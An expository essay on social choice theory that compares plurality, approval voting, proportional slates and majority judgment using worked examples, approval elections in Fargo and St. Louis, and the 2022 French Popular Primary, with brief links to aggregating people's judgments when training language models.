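# Approval voting, proportional approval and the aggregation of many people's evaluations into one representative output

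## Ballots, voting rules and three kinds of output

Social choice theory studies procedures that combine many people's votes, preferences or judgments into one collective result, such as the winner of an election, a list of projects that a city will fund, or an AI model's answer to a contested question. People disagree about the options, but the one result has to represent all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Researchers typically specify properties that a procedure should have and then prove which procedures, if any, have them.

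People can disagree because they judge the same fact differently or because they want different things. Jurors deciding whether a defendant is guilty are all judging the same fact. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror judges independently and is right more often than not, a majority of the jury is more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. The theorem treats votes as noisy measurements of one truth. People who disagree about how to spend public money may instead want different things, in which case their disagreement is not noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, which developers commonly train on people's comparisons of two responses. The standard methods treat conflicting comparisons as errors around a shared judgment. When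 the people comparing responses hold different values, this training settles a trade-off between those values without anyone having stated it.

### Four ballots

A procedure can use only the information its ballots record. On the simplest ballot, the voter names one option. On an approval ballot, the voter marks every option they find acceptable, without ranking them. On a grade ballot, the voter gives each option a grade from a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4 or "poor" to "excellent", and may give several options the same grade. On a ranking ballot, the voter orders the options from best to worst.

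A single mark takes little effort but shows almost nothing about the options the voter did not name, which the voter may like nearly as much as the favourite or find intolerable. A ranking shows the order of the voter's preferences but not how strong they are, and it becomes laborious when there are dozens of options. Approvals show where a voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that neither this line nor the ranking follows from the other. A voter who prefers a library to a park and a park to a car park could honestly approve only the library, or both the library and the park.

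Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, count low effort and clear meaning among the merits of approval ballots, but they also name two limits. Although the meaning of a mark is plain, a voter who leaves an option unmarked may oppose it or have no view of it. Voters also cannot express connections between options, for instance that two projects make sense only together. This second limit hardly matters when choosing a single winner, but it can matter a good deal when the result is a set.

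### Plurality, pairwise majority and Arrow's theorem

For a choice between two options there is a strong argument for majority rule. May's theorem, from 1952, shows that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to a change of votes in the direction of the change, so that one switched vote breaks a tie. With three or more options, "what the majority wants" has several meanings. The entry on voting methods illustrates them with 21 voters and four candidates, here W, X, Y and Z:

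| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

Under plurality, each voter marks one option and the option with the most marks wins. W wins with 8 marks, although 13 of the 21 voters rank W last. Pairwise majority uses the whole ranking. It compares two options at a time, and the one that more voters prefer wins the comparison. Y beats W by 13 to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7. An option that beats every other option this way is the Condorcet winner.

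The Borda count also considers the size of each victory. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. X wins with 44 points to Y's 38, because X loses to Y by a single vote but beats Z by 21 to 0. The same rankings make W, Y or X the winner, depending on the rule, and theorists still disagree on whether Y or X should win.

A Condorcet winner need not exist at all. Three voters and three options are enough for a cycle:

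1. P over Q over R
2. Q over R over P
3. R over P over Q

Two of the three voters prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whichever option the group chooses, two voters would both prefer the same alternative. Such cycles do not arise among an odd number of voters if all the options lie on one scale, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. Opinions on several issues at once seldom meet these conditions.

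Some theorists would not always elect a Condorcet winner, even when one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells Condorcet's example with 81 voters, in which P beats Q by 41 to 40 and also beats R. Donald Saari, a critic of the Condorcet criterion, sets aside 33 of these voters because their rankings form balanced cycles, which he argues cancel out. Among the remaining 48, Q beats P by 28 to 20. Defenders of P reply that no challenger can defeat it in a head-to-head vote.

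Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 generalises the difficulty. It covers procedures that turn everybody's rankings into one collective ranking, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives a modern form with five conditions. The procedure must work for every possible combination of rankings. It must always return an ordering, never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. No one person's strict preferences may prevail in every case. The collective order of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority can return a cycle, and under the Borda count a voter can reverse the order of two options by moving a third. The theorem concerns rankings, however, and median grades satisfy the corresponding conditions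 if voters share an understanding of what each grade means.

### A hundred people and one compromise

A small example can show how different rules treat the same opinions. Suppose 100 people evaluate statements on a public question. They form three groups: A with 60 members, B with 30 and C with 10. Each group has at least ten statements that all its members approve and nobody else does. There is also a compromise statement, M, which everyone in B and C approves, as do 35 members of A.

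| Statement | Approvals in A (60 people) | Approvals in B (30 people) | Approvals in C (10 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any A statement | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Any B statement | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Any C statement | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 35 | 30 | 10 | 75 |

If A's members all put the same A statement first, it wins under plurality with 60 votes. It is also the Condorcet winner, since 60 people prefer it to anything else. Under approval voting, the option with the most approvals wins, which here is M, with 75. The winners differ even though nobody's preferences have changed, because plurality counts only first choices while approval voting counts every option a person finds acceptable.

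Both results depend on things other than people's opinions. Suppose A's members spread their single marks evenly over ten A statements that they like about equally. Each of these statements receives six marks, and if B's members all mark the same B statement, it wins with 30, although 70 people do not approve it. Under approval voting, the number of similar A statements makes no difference, because A's members can approve all of them. But M's victory depends on how much those members must like a statement before they approve it. If 16 of the 35 who approve M withhold that approval, even without changing how they rank the statements, M falls to 59 and an A statement wins with 60.

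### One option, a slate, or shares

A voting procedure can return three kinds of output. The first is a single winner, as in an election for mayor. The second is a slate, a chosen set of *k* options, which the technical literature calls a committee even when the options are films or search results. The third divides something among the options in shares, as when a budget goes to several projects in different amounts. A lottery uses such shares as probabilities and draws one option. Language models work somewhat like lotteries. Halpern and colleagues represent a model as a policy that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so two users who ask the same question may receive different answers.

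What it means for an output to be representative depends on its form. It might be the output with the most support, one that reflects the groups in proportion to their size, or one that all camps can accept. In the example, with M and the groups' own statements as the options, these readings come apart as follows:

| Output | Most supported | Proportional | Acceptable to all camps |
|---|---|---|---|
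| Single option | An A statement by first choices, M by approvals | Not possible in any direct sense, as one place cannot be split 60/30/10 | M, with a majority in each group |
| Slate of ten | M and nine A statements | Six A statements, three B statements and one C statement | M and any nine others that include an A statement, so that everyone approves something |
| Shares or lottery | Everything on M, by approvals | 60% on an A statement, 30% on a B statement, 10% on a C statement | Most or all of the weight on M |

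*Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) sets out two common scores that make these intuitions exact for slates. One adds up all the approvals that the chosen options receive, and the other counts the people who approve at least one of them. With three places to fill and M left aside, three A statements collect 180 approvals but leave 40 people without a statement they approve. One statement from each group covers all 100 people but collects only 100 approvals. Two A statements and one B statement match the groups' sizes most closely, with 150 approvals and 90 people covered. Lackner and Skowron draw the same contrast with groups of 66, 33 and 1, and regard all three slates as sensible.

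With the compromise M available, the slate of M and two A statements collects 195 approvals, more than any other slate of three, and also covers everyone. Total support and coverage therefore no longer conflict, but each member of B and C approves only one statement on this slate, while each member of A approves two or three. Whether that is proportional depends on how much a shared statement counts towards a group's fair share, and voting rules such as proportional approval voting (PAV) differ from a plain count of approvals on this point. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) compares the slates that different rules choose in more varied elections, and finds that slates with the most approvals tend to be far from those with the widest coverage. Proportional rules give slates between these two, often closer to the slates with the most approvals.

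Acceptability to all camps is harder to define, because someone has to decide what the camps are and how much acceptance is enough. M passes if a majority of each group is enough, since 35 of A's 60 members (about 58%) accept it, but fails if everyone must accept it. Halpern and colleagues recall the classic criticism that the Borda count rewards broad, middling acceptability and so can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. A similar criticism could apply to approval counts, which give a statement that people merely tolerate the same credit as one they love.

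A single output also leaves things out, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) states as a proposition about training data for language models. If a prompt has several valid responses and the procedure keeps only the one that most people accept, the target loses at least one valid response. This follows directly from the definitions and does not measure how much is lost. The loss is trivial if the missing response is a paraphrase of the winner, but not if it is the only statement that a tenth of the population would have chosen.

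One way to seek proportionality in a single text is to choose a proportional slate and then merge it. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study a design in which an AI model consults simulations of individual people before it answers a contested question. The system selects about ten people for each question from a pool of perhaps 1,000 simulated people. A group that makes up a fraction *ℓ*/*k* of the population has a claim to *ℓ* of the *k* places, and the strength of the claim depends on how highly its members value some response in common. In the example, with ten places, A would have a claim to six, B to three and C to one. The model then writes one answer from the ten responses. Kraiczy and colleagues prove guarantees for the selection of the ten and leave the writing step to future work. The guarantees would therefore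 hold whether the model wrote a compromise like M, a summary of three positions, or a text that mentions C's view in half a sentence.

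## Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Approval voting is among the simplest ways to choose a single winner, which is the simplest of the three kinds of output. Two American cities have used it to fill public offices. Fargo, North Dakota, elected its mayor and commissioners by approval voting from 2020 to 2024, before the state banned it. St. Louis, Missouri, has used it since 2021 to choose two finalists for each office.

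### Fargo, 2016 to 2026

Fargo used to elect its commissioners by plurality in a single round, often with many candidates. In 2016 eleven candidates competed for two seats, and the winners took 16% and 15% of the votes cast. Each voter could mark two names, so about 30% and 28% of voters supported the winners, according to testimony in the North Dakota Legislature's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). A task force studied the alternatives and recommended approval voting, but the commission took no action. Residents then put the question on the ballot, and in November 2018 they adopted approval voting by 30,092 votes to 17,282, or 63.5%, according to the leaflet *Approval Voting in North Dakota*. The change applied to elections for mayor, commissioners and municipal judge, but not for the school and park boards.

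Fargo's approval voting measure required officials to report each candidate's approvals as a share of all ballots. They instead published each candidate's share of all approvals, which can fall as voters approve more candidates. Supporters of the reform calculated their own percentages for 2020 using a preliminary count of 18,805 ballots, and found that both winners had more than 50%. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) traced the error in these percentages and counted 23,819 ballots from precinct records, which gave the winners 44% and 42%. *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* (Raleigh, 2020) now reports the same figures.

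The number of ballots cast in 2022 is uncertain, and so is Mayor Tim Mahoney's share. *Fargo, ND Mayor* (approval.vote, 2022) gives his share as 64.6%, based on 15,090 ballots. *Fargo’s Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin, 2022) now gives revised averages of 1.37 approvals per ballot for mayor and 2.90 for the commission. Dividing the approval totals in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV* (Smith, 2022) by these averages gives about 17,500 ballots for the mayoral race and 16,000 for the commission race, although both races were on the same ballot. Mahoney's share would be 56% with the first count or 61% with the second, still a majority.

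The table gives the commission results as shares of voters so that the races can be compared. The 2018 shares are estimates based on the winners' 18% and 16.5% of votes cast, the 2022 shares use the revised commission average, and the 2026 shares use the number of votes for mayor as the number of voters. The 2024 figures come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024) and may be somewhat high if its ballot count was again too low.

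| Year | Rule | Candidates for two seats | Winners' shares of voters | Marks per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Plurality, up to two marks | 11 | 30%, 28% | about 1.9 |
| 2018 | Plurality, up to two marks | 9 | about 29%, 26% | 1.6 |
| 2020 | Approval | 7 | 44%, 42% | 1.8 |
| 2022 | Approval | 15 | about 40%, 37% | 2.9 |
| 2024 | Approval | 7 | 46%, 45% | 2.2 |
| 2026 | Plurality, up to two marks | 8 | about 31%, 30% | about 1.75 |

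Winners had wider support in all three approval elections than in the three plurality elections. This is partly because more marks per ballot raise candidates' shares even if the same people win. That cannot be the whole explanation, because voters made almost as many marks in 2026 as in 2020. But the candidates also differed from year to year, and six elections are too few to separate the effect of the candidates from the effect of the voting rule.

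The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting and helped to pass the Fargo measure, ran a poll with the firm Change Research in the week before the 2020 election. Raleigh reports that of 505 likely voters, 71% called the method easy and 62% liked it. In a 2022 poll, only 51% of respondents could correctly identify what approval voting was, according to FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting*. FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, a rival method, and its comparison does not name the poll's sponsor.

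Opposition in the state legislature ended Fargo's use of approval voting. In 2023, both chambers passed Representative Ben Koppelman's bill to ban the method, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it as an intrusion on local control, and the Senate sustained the veto. Koppelman tried again in 2025 with the support of the secretary of state, who wanted uniform elections. One Fargo resident told the North Dakota Legislature that only 13.86% and 12.58% of voters had elected the 2022 commissioners. Those figures were the winners' shares of all approvals, and the share of voters who approved of each winner was roughly three times as high. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed the ban on April 16, 2025. Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* notes that the ban also covers ranked-choice voting, which no North Dakota city used.

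In June 2026 Fargo voted by plurality again. Before the election Andrew Eggers, a political scientist, warned in MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) that a five-way race for mayor could elect someone with little support. Josh Boschee won with 10,103 of 21,627 votes, or 46.7%, according to the official *North Dakota Election Results*. Michelle Turnberg came second with 27.7%. Vote splitting probably did not keep Turnberg from winning, because she would have needed a net gain of more than 4,122 votes from the 5,531 cast for the other three candidates. Since voters could choose only one candidate, the results don't show whether another candidate was acceptable to more people than Boschee was.

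### St. Louis and California

Plurality voting drew a similar complaint in St. Louis, where Lyda Krewson won the 2017 Democratic primary for mayor with 32% of the vote, according to MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election*. In November 2020, voters chose 68% to 32% to replace the party primaries with one open primary that uses approval voting. The two candidates with the most approvals meet in a runoff a month later.

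In the first such primary for mayor, in March 2021, voters gave an average of 1.6 approvals per ballot. Tishaura Jones received approval from 57.0% of voters, Cara Spencer from 46.4%, Lewis Reed from 38.6% and Andrew Jones from 14.4%, according to approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021). Tishaura Jones then beat Spencer in the runoff by 30,166 votes to 27,865. In the March 2025 primary, the average fell to 1.4 approvals per ballot. Spencer received approval from 68% of voters and Tishaura Jones from 33%, and Spencer won the runoff.

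Missouri voters banned ranked-choice voting in November 2024. The amendment exempted St. Louis's municipal elections, as Call Newspapers reported, so the city has kept approval voting.

The next vote on the method may come in California. Winger (2026), in *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, reported in November 2026 that supporters had permission to collect the 546,651 signatures they need. Their measure would let voters approve any number of candidates in non-presidential primaries, and the top two would still advance to the general election. The campaign aims for the November 2028 ballot. Its main example, given in California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), is the 2026 primary for governor, in which 61 candidates ran and the two who advanced received 28% and 24.6% of the vote.

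### When honest approval is the best strategy

The modern theory of approval voting goes back to Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn's 1978 analysis. Their strongest results concern voters who see options only as acceptable or unacceptable and do not care which acceptable option wins. Such a voter can do no better than to approve every acceptable option, however others vote, because each approval can only help an acceptable option beat an unacceptable one.

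If all voters are like this and vote honestly, no other option can beat the winner head to head. Voters who approve both or neither of two options are indifferent between them, and everyone else prefers the one they approve. One option's margin over another in a head-to-head vote therefore equals the difference between their approval totals. An option with more approvals than any other beats every rival, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

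The argument fails when voters distinguish three levels. In the earlier example of 100 people, the compromise M won although a majority preferred an A statement to it. The 35 members of A who approved both preferred the A statement, but their ballots could not record that preference.

When a voter has three levels of preference, the best ballot also depends on how other people vote. A voter who likes one candidate, tolerates a second and dreads a third should always approve the first and never the third. Approving the second helps the voter if the close race is between the second and third candidates, but hurts if it is between the first and second.

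### The Burr dilemma

The political scientist Jack Nagel called one form of this problem the "Burr dilemma", after the US presidential election of 1800. Each elector then had two votes of equal weight. The Republican electors wanted Thomas Jefferson to be president, but they all voted for both him and Aaron Burr, and the two tied. If many of Jefferson's supporters and many of Burr's had withheld their second votes to avoid a tie, John Adams, who opposed both, could have won.

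Suppose 100 voters choose among J, K and L:

- 31 prefer J, then K, then L
- 29 prefer K, then J, then L
- 20 prefer L, then J, then K
- 20 prefer L, then K, then J

J is the Condorcet winner, beating K by 51 to 49 and L by 60 to 40. L loses to both of the others. If L's supporters approve only L, the outcome depends on how many of the other 60 share their approval:

| What supporters of J and K do | J | K | L | Winner |
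|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approve both J and K | 60 | 60 | 40 | Tie between J and K |
| 10 of J's supporters drop K | 60 | 50 | 40 | J |
| 21 in each camp approve only their favourite | 39 | 39 | 40 | L |
| All approve only their favourite | 31 | 29 | 40 | L |

Each voter's ranking is the same in every row, and every ballot is honest in the sense that nobody approves a candidate while leaving out one they like better. A few of J's supporters can break the tie in J's favour by dropping K. If too many people in both camps reason the same way, they elect the candidate whom all 60 like least.

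### Strategy in a large electorate

In a large electorate, one ballot changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Roger Myerson and Robert Weber based their 1993 theory of voting equilibria on this. Suppose a supporter of J values a win by J at 10, by K at 6 and by L at 0. By also approving K, the voter gains 6 if K and L are about to tie, and loses 4 if J and K are. The voter should approve K if a tie between K and L is more than two-thirds as likely as a tie between J and K. With more candidates, the voter adds up such gains and losses over all possible ties.

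In an equilibrium, the ballots produce a result that matches the expectations voters had when they cast them. Voters must expect ties between the leading candidates to be far more likely than ties involving candidates further behind. A clear victory for L is not an equilibrium. If everyone expected L to lead, the only ties worth considering would be ties with L, so supporters of J and K would approve whichever of the two could catch up, or both, and L would lose. The Burr dilemma is therefore most dangerous when voters lack good information or think that L has no chance.

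In 2009, Jean-François Laslier turned this reasoning into a simple "leader rule". A voter approves every candidate they prefer to the expected winner. They also approve the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. Laslier derived the rule for a large electorate in which each mark has a small, independent chance of being recorded wrongly.

In the example, suppose polls put J first and K second. Supporters of J approve only J, and supporters of K approve only K. Of L's 40 supporters, the 20 who rank J second approve L and J, and the other 20 approve L and K. The totals are 51 for J, 49 for K and 40 for L, the same order as in the polls. L's supporters decide the race between J and K without giving up their support for L. If they approve only L while everyone else follows the rule, L wins with 40.

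When voters follow the rule, have strict preferences and predict the first two places correctly, with no ties, the winner must be a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. Everyone who prefers the leader to the runner-up approves the leader, and everyone else approves the runner-up. Since the leader has more approvals, a majority prefers the leader to the runner-up. The voters who approve any other candidate are those who prefer that candidate to the leader. They are fewer than the voters who approve the runner-up, so they are also a minority.

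Matías Núñez showed in 2010 that this guarantee depends on the model of uncertainty. In his counterexamples, the number of voters is random and the Condorcet winner loses in some equilibria. Voters can approve several candidates, so two candidates with many of the same supporters gain and lose votes together. The most likely tie for first place may then not be between the two expected leaders, so voters who follow the leader rule can end up comparing the wrong candidates.

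Individual ballots from St. Louis allow a partial check of these ideas. The table uses the March 2025 records in approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025).

| Candidate | Share of voters approving | Of these, approved nobody else | Of these, also approved Spencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 68% | 61.2% | – |
| Tishaura Jones | 33% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| Michael Butler | 25% | 15.6% | 60.6% |
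| Andrew Jones | 14% | 16.9% | 67.1% |

Most people who approved one of the two leading candidates, Spencer and Tishaura Jones, approved nobody else, while most who approved a trailing candidate also approved Spencer. The two leaders received 72% of all approvals but 91% of the ballots with a single name. Strategic voting would produce roughly this pattern, but so could honest voting if many supporters of the leaders found nobody else acceptable. The runoff also changes voters' strategic calculation, because second place is enough to advance.

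### Objections and replies

Koppelman's main complaint was that approval voting favours bland candidates. He told MPR News that it rewards those who "pander to the middle" and hide their beliefs. Denise Kolpack, who won a commission seat in 2022, described a milder version of this to the North Dakota Legislature, saying she had asked voters who agreed with something she said to add her to their list. Defenders answered that the 2024 election had produced one conservative and one liberal commissioner, but this is weak evidence because two people won and voters could support both. The complaint seems to have some basis in theory. If opinion runs along one scale and voters follow the leader rule, the median voter's favourite wins. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the office should go to the candidate whom no majority would replace with another or to the one with the most committed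 supporters.

A candidate whom a majority likes best can also lose under approval voting, as the A statement did in the earlier example. FairVote cites a 2021 race in a St. Louis ward, where the primary leader had 69% approval and the runner-up 46%, yet the runner-up won the runoff. Voters who approved both may have preferred the runner-up, but the electorate also changed between rounds, with citywide turnout 30% higher in the second. Brams accepts that an approval winner can lose head to head, and argues that voters' judgments of who is acceptable should take precedence. A majority that disagrees can always elect its favourite by approving nobody else, but its members have to know that they are a majority, and they give up the chance to show who else they would accept.

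If every voter approved only one candidate, approval voting would work the same way as plurality voting. In a 2022 Fargo poll cited by FairVote, 60% of respondents had approved only one of the seven candidates for mayor, and in St. Louis in 2025, 67% of ballots approved only one candidate. Mahoney expected every candidate to tell supporters to "just vote once". Smith, a combative defender of approval voting, replies that this is good advice only for supporters of the front-runners. For example, a voter whose first choice was Hukun Dabar, who finished fourth, and whose second choice was Mahoney would have wasted most of their influence by approving only Dabar. From such reasoning, Smith predicted an average of 1.4 to 1.9 approvals per ballot and considered the 1.59 then on record a success. The revised average is 1.37, just below that range. Ballots with several approvals can still decide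 a close race when they are a minority, so a high share of single-approval ballots does not make the method pointless.

David Kimball, a political scientist in St. Louis, found that voters in majority-white wards were more likely to approve several candidates than voters in majority-Black wards. FairVote infers from this that white voters probably had more say over the finalists. But more marks do not always mean more influence, because a ballot that approves everyone does not affect the result, and no ballot can add more than one vote to the gap between two candidates. The difference between wards matters if Black voters who found several candidates acceptable did not know that they could mark them all.

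The last objection is that an approval has no fixed meaning, because each voter sets their own threshold. Under the leader rule, that threshold moves with the polls, so a voter whose opinion of a candidate hasn't changed may approve them in one election and not the next. Brams and Fishburn saw this freedom as part of the method's appeal, since voters can adapt their ballots to the candidates running. Grades with verbal labels offer more levels, but voters must still decide where each one begins. Approvals may be enough to choose a mayor, but they are harder to read as a measure of public support, because the 57% who approved Tishaura Jones in 2021 included both enthusiasts and people who merely preferred her to Reed.

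## Grades instead of approvals: the French Popular Primary of 2022

In January 2022, hundreds of thousands of people graded candidates instead of approving them in the Popular Primary, an online vote that independent activists organised for the French left. Several left-wing candidates were already running for president, and the activists hoped voters would settle on one. La Vie des idées (2022) described it as a new form of primary, meant to overcome party divisions rather than produce one party's candidate.

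Voters had to be French and over 16, and to agree with a common platform. Of the 466,895 people registered, 392,738 (84.1%) voted. The organisers could not verify identities, and someone with several email addresses could register more than once. Each voter graded all seven candidates on a five-step scale familiar from French schools: *très bien*, *bien*, *assez bien*, *passable* and *insuffisant*.

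| Candidate | Very good | Good | Fairly good | Acceptable | Insufficient | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiane Taubira | 49.4% | 18.0% | 11.7% | 7.9% | 13.0% | Good + |
| Yannick Jadot | 21.6% | 23.1% | 20.6% | 15.5% | 19.2% | Fairly good + |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 20.5% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 29.2% | Fairly good − |
| Pierre Larrouturou | 13.4% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 34.6% | Acceptable + |
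| Anne Hidalgo | 6.3% | 13.4% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 35.8% | Acceptable + |
| Charlotte Marchandise | 3.4% | 8.9% | 19.6% | 21.9% | 46.2% | Acceptable − |
| Anna Agueb-Porterie | 2.9% | 7.3% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 50.6% | Insufficient |

Former justice minister Taubira won, but she was the only well-known candidate who had agreed to take part. The organisers had put Jadot, Mélenchon and Hidalgo on the ballot although all three refused to participate. Hidalgo dismissed the result as "one more candidacy", The Connexion reported, and Mélenchon said it changed nothing. Taubira left the race on 2 March with 181 of the 500 endorsements from elected officials that a presidential candidate needs. The organisers then backed Mélenchon, who had come third.

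The primary failed to unite the left because the main rivals had never agreed to abide by it, not because of its voting rule. Averaging these grades would have put all seven candidates in the same order, as would counting approvals with the cut-off at any grade. The rivals' supporters also had less reason to vote, so the grades may not represent left-wing opinion as a whole.

### From grades to a ranking

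The primary used majority judgment, a rule that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed in the 2000s. It orders each candidate's grades from best to worst and takes the middle one, the median. The candidate with the best median wins. Taubira's median was "good", because 49.4% of voters graded her "very good", the top grade, and 67.4% graded her at least "good". If another 0.6% of voters had given her the top grade, her median would have been "very good".

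When two candidates share a median grade, their order depends on which is largest among four groups, the voters who graded each candidate above the median and those who graded each below it. Jadot and Mélenchon both had a median of "fairly good". 44.7% of voters graded Jadot higher than that and 34.8% lower, while 35.8% graded Mélenchon higher and 47.5% lower. The largest group was the 47.5% who graded Mélenchon below "fairly good", so he ranked behind Jadot. A plus or minus after the median grade shows whether more voters graded the candidate above or below it. In small groups, where these shares may tie, the full procedure removes one median grade from each candidate and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ.

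Range voting uses numerical scores and elects the candidate with the highest average. Approval voting can serve as a version of either rule with only two grades. Five raters and two options are enough to show how the rules can disagree:

| Option | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Median | Approvals if cut-off is 3 | Approvals if cut-off is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
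| X | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Four of the five raters score X above Y, and X has the higher mean. Y has the higher median because three raters give it at least 3, while only two give X more than 2. Approval voting picks Y if the cut-off is 3 and X if it is 2.

In *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, Laslier (2018) explains the median rule as an approval cut-off that starts at the highest grade and moves down until a majority grades some option at or above it. With the cut-off at 5 or 4, X has two supporters and Y has none. At 3, Y has three and wins. The ballots therefore determine the cut-off, and how far each score lies above or below it does not affect the result.

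### A shared language of grades

Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, argue that grades should be words with a common meaning. Voters may disagree about whether 80 out of 100 is excellent or middling, but French voters learned at school what *assez bien* means. If voters judge each candidate against such a standard, a candidate's withdrawal leaves the other candidates' grades unchanged, which is why median grades can escape Arrow's theorem.

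They tested this in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, during the first round of the 2007 presidential election. Voters in three precincts used the grades at similar rates. In each precinct, for example, the average ballot contained 0.7 top grades and between 4.3 and 4.8 of the lowest. This is consistent with voters sharing a common language but doesn't prove that they do, because people who grade candidates against each other could also produce stable rates. Balinski and Laraki make the same argument against approval voting. Voters approved 19.7% of the candidates in a 2002 experiment and 19.4% in a 2007 experiment with different candidates, which suggested to Balinski and Laraki that voters were comparing candidates rather than applying a fixed standard.

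### How much exaggeration can achieve

Their other main argument is that medians resist exaggeration. A voter who already grades a candidate above the median cannot help that candidate by giving a higher grade. Voters who only want a candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion can do no better than grade honestly. A voter who prefers one of two candidates may be able to raise the favourite's standing or lower the rival's, but never both.

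*Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire* (Balinski, 2018) illustrates this with a poll from the week before the 2012 presidential election. On a scale from 0 to 6, François Hollande averaged 3.00 and Nicolas Sarkozy 2.48. If 86% of the respondents who preferred Sarkozy had given him the top grade and Hollande the bottom one, Sarkozy would have had the higher average, 2.94 to 2.56, but Hollande would still have won under majority judgment.

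Laslier replies that exaggeration remains the natural strategy when two candidates are close. The five-rater example supports this, because any one of the four raters who prefer X could have made X win under the median rule. Rater 4 or 5 could have raised X to 5, or rater 1 or 2 could have lowered Y to 1.

Balinski and Laraki's simulations also show that medians protect only partly against exaggeration. They drew 10,000 samples of 201 Orsay ballots and let the runner-up's supporters exaggerate if they had graded the runner-up at least two steps above the winner. This changed the winner in 98% of samples under averaging and 26% under majority judgment. When they drew from 501 ballots chosen to match the national vote, the figures rose to almost 100% and 75%. Medians resisted exaggeration better than averages in both cases, but not strongly in the second.

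### The same voters under several rules

In *Framed Field Experiments*, Baujard (2010) traces a French series of large voting experiments back to the presidential election of 2002. Researchers invited people who had just voted officially to fill in a second ballot under a different rule. The first experiment, held in Orsay and the village of Gy-les-Nonains, used approval voting. Lionel Jospin came first of the 16 candidates with 40.5% approval. Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had beaten him to the national runoff, came eleventh with 14.6%.

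In Orsay in 2007, 1,733 people cast valid majority judgment ballots, using the five grades that the Popular Primary later adopted and a lower one, "to reject". The centrist François Bayrou came third in the official vote in these precincts, behind Ségolène Royal and Sarkozy. He won under majority judgment and was also the Condorcet winner according to the grades. *Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment*, a page by supporters of range voting, finds that averaging the grades also elects Bayrou.

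Voters in Orsay favored Bayrou more than voters in France as a whole did, so Balinski and Laraki also compared the rules on the 501 ballots that matched the national vote. The table shows how often each main candidate won in 10,000 samples of 201 ballots and leaves out ties and cycles. Balinski and Laraki translate the top three grades as "excellent", "very good" and "good", but the table keeps the literal translations used for the primary.

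| Rule applied to the grades | Bayrou | Sarkozy | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Two rounds | 1% | 82% | 11% |
| Approval, cut-off at "good" | 7% | 79% | 5% |
| Majority judgment | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| Condorcet winner | 83% | 10% | 1% |
| Average grade | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| Approval, cut-off at "fairly good" | 95% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Borda count | almost 100% | 0% | under 1% |

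Moving the approval cut-off by one grade changed the usual winner from Sarkozy to Bayrou. The cut-off also matters in the 2012 poll, where Bayrou leads Hollande by 59.3% to 56.7% if approval starts at "fairly good", but Hollande leads by 45.1% to 34.1% if it starts at "good". Under majority judgment, both had a median of "fairly good" and Hollande ranked first. However, these comparisons apply several rules to the same grades, and voters might have graded differently if each rule had actually been used.

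Voters do not seem to use a fixed grade as their cut-off for approval. Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim ran an approval vote in six other precincts in 2007, where voters approved an average of 2.33 candidates. In Orsay, voters graded an average of 1.94 candidates "good" or better and 3.44 "fairly good" or better, so neither cut-off matches. Balinski and Laraki came closest, at 2.26, by assuming that voters approve every candidate they grade "good" or better, or their highest-graded candidates if none reaches "good". The evidence is indirect because the approvals and the grades came from voters in different places.

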